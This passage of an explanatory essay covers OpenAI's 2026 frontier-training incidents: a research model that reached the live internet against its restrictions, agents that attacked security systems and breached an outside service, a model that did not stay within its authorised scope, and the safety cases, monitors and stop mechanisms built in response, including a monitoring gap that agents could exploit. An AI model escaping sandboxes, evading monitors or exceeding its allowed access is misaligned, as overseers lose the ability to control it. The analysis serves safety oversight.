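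No safeguard failed in this case, but capability had outgrown the controls that OpenAI considered adequate for Sol, and the company's caution was justified. OpenAI learned this by measuring a model that already existed. A developer that waits for such a measurement may have to run the stronger model for some time under safeguards chosen for a weaker one.

The two-week pause in RL training was a response partly to Astra and partly to the July attack. The company kept the largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. It used results from smaller runs to decide whether the largest was safe to start, so it was relying on those results to hold for the larger run.

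OpenAI also wrote a test based on the July attack. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and checked whether they would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A more capable model can therefore be better behaved than its predecessor, at least on a test resembling a failure its developer already knew about. Astra might also have recognised the test, or might fail in ways the test does not cover.

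### The September escape

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training, possibly in a different run, reached the internet. It had been given a search task and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it sent questions to a public chatbot.

Before the run, OpenAI wrote down why it thought the run was safe. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company's argument assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false because the network controls were misconfigured, but monitoring did detect the breach. According to Business Today, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

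The argument also needed someone to stop the run in time, but staff stopped it by hand only about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, and when it did not, staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop at all.

Misconfiguration was the main cause, but the model's alignment also contributed, because the model looked for a way around its restrictions. OpenAI says its reward signal already penalised this behaviour correctly. But in RL, a model is penalised for an action only after taking it. Penalties for similar actions may make a first escape less likely, but they cannot rule it out. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

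The company also stopped training, evaluating and using its most capable models with tools. During the 11-day stop, it set teams of agents to attack its own research environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services. These weaknesses let the agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

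The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found a weakness in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

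### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

On 1 September, OpenAI called the original Astra its most aligned model to date and singled out how it stayed within its authorised scope. The next version did not do so reliably. This is fairly good evidence that a developer cannot assume a new model will be as aligned as the last, even when the name suggests a small step. Based on the report, the cause seems to have been an alignment problem rather than a misjudged level of capability or a misconfiguration.

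The tests did find the problem before the public had access, so OpenAI's practice of testing each new model again worked here.

### Safety cases for RL training

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted training as part of development but focused mainly on deployment inside a company.

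OpenAI applied the idea to training on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. This comes close to conceding that evidence from one level does not fully carry over to the next.

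The Indian Express sets out the guidelines, which cover three kinds of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, use both agents and people to check the training data, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level at which this blocks further progress.
- **Containment.** Developers should strengthen the sandboxes and the systems that host them, and use checkpoints from frontier runs to look for gaps. The search should include every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of the web.
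- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Records of what agents did should be impossible to alter afterwards.

The guidelines cover only RL training, so they do not apply to pretraining or to a company's use of the finished model.

Writing the argument down is useful even when it turns out to be wrong. After the September escape, OpenAI could identify the assumption that had failed. A vaguer belief that the run was safe would have been harder to correct and would have made the escape easier for staff to explain away.

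A safety case can also show how small declines in several safeguards compound. Suppose isolation fails in 2% of runs and monitoring misses 5% of escapes. If the two failures are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in 0.1% of runs. If those rates rise to 10% and 20% against a stronger model, an escape goes unnoticed in 2% of runs, which is 20 times as often. A developer that reused the old figures would greatly underestimate the risk. If the same skill helps a model escape and avoid detection, the failures are not independent and the true figure is even higher.

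### Reviews at each stage

By November, OpenAI had extended this approach beyond training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board may oversee them.

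OpenAI changes its mix of safeguards from stage to stage. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees start to use a model, the model can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its internal systems, according to IT之家, and OpenAI relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding software. A review therefore has to judge whether good behaviour in a closed environment will continue in a more open one. It may not continue even if the model's capability has not changed, so this is a separate question from whether safeguards hold for stronger models.

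OpenAI also keeps testing the enclosure with its strongest models. Teams of these models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. This approach and the use of checkpoints from the run itself are the best ways so far to avoid testing with models that are too weak, because the attacker is about as capable as the model that the enclosure has to contain. The test also does not depend on whether the models would misbehave unprompted, because OpenAI tells them to attack.

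If such an attacker escapes, the developer has found a real gap. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because later training may produce a better attacker. The September guidelines require a safety analysis before a developer uses checkpoints in this way. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepts it cannot guarantee isolation against more capable models.

The company has therefore also tried to make stopping faster. A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so research projects do not need to build their own off switch. If Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output.

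### Replaying July with the new monitoring

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

This result is encouraging, but the evidence has two weaknesses. OpenAI designed the monitoring system after the attack, so it knew what the system had to catch. The recorded agents also could not react to being watched, whereas a live model might change its behaviour. The September escape was a fairer test because it was new and OpenAI had not planned it. The system flagged that escape even sooner.

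A delay like the one in stopping the September run matters more for stronger models. The manual stop came up to about 2 hours and 50 minutes after the breach. The July agents needed more than 30 hours to get from escape to attack, so a response at September's speed would have stopped them with plenty of time left. Agents ten times as fast would need only about three hours, and the same response would barely be quick enough. An unchanged safeguard can therefore become inadequate as models get faster. A reliable stop within 35 seconds would remove most of the delay, provided that someone, or an automatic rule, gives the order promptly.

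### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Many of these monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

Models are likely to become harder to monitor as they improve, a concern that Kaplan and Pachocki share. A weaker model may need to write out a long plan that a stronger one can form in a single step.

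Suppose a monitor catches 96% of misconduct when the model writes out its reasoning and 60% when the monitor sees only the actions. If a weaker model writes out its reasoning in 90% of cases, the monitor catches about 92% overall. If a stronger model does so in only half of cases, the monitor catches 78%. The same monitor therefore misses 22% of the stronger model's misconduct, compared with about 8% of the weaker model's.

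Developers can take some precautions. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders used in training should not see a model's reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide bad intentions. The first layer of OpenAI's monitoring looks for patterns in a model's internal activity, so it does not depend on the model writing anything down. OpenAI also measures monitorability during training and again before deployment, which is safer than assuming the last model's figure still applies.

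Outsiders will soon be able to check some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to undermine their developers, whether models do so in demanding tests, whether they have tried it in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. The last question bears most directly on whether safeguards carry over to stronger models, because the other three would be hard to answer if models could hide this reasoning. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that they will not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised.

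### Weak security or misjudged capability

In September, OpenAI had misconfigured its network, and in July it had left some runs unmonitored. A sceptic could say that these cases have little to do with capability, because competent security staff would have prevented both, and that the remedy is better engineering.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the July attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and that the company puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. An article on the website of US congressman Lieu's office describes a similar incident, in which a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access.

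A gap in security does harm only if the model can find it and tries to use it. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find a weakness in its sandbox that earlier models had never found. The sandbox was as secure as before, but it had been good enough only for models that gave up, which OpenAI could not have known from their behaviour. Some of the gaps would also have been very hard for people to find, even with ordinary care. During the September stop, OpenAI's agents discovered that a bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February without knowing that it was a security risk, and had not yet released a new version.

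OpenAI seems to accept both explanations. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company acknowledges that models had improved quickly at cybersecurity and that its safety assumptions had not been strong enough.

OpenAI could test the two explanations by rebuilding the July and September environments on an isolated network, with the same faults, and running a series of older models in them on the same tasks. If models from a year earlier also got out, weak security would be the better explanation, and tests on weaker models would have been enough to prevent the incidents. If only the newest models got out, OpenAI had misjudged how capable a model its enclosure could hold, and the earlier tests could not have revealed the problem.

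Until someone does this, the September escape looks mostly like a security failure, and the July attack looks like a mixture. A developer can still learn a lot from weaker models about simple faults, such as an alarm that does not stop a run or a service left open by mistake. It can learn much less about flaws that only a stronger model can find, or about what a more persistent model will do when it reaches a limit.
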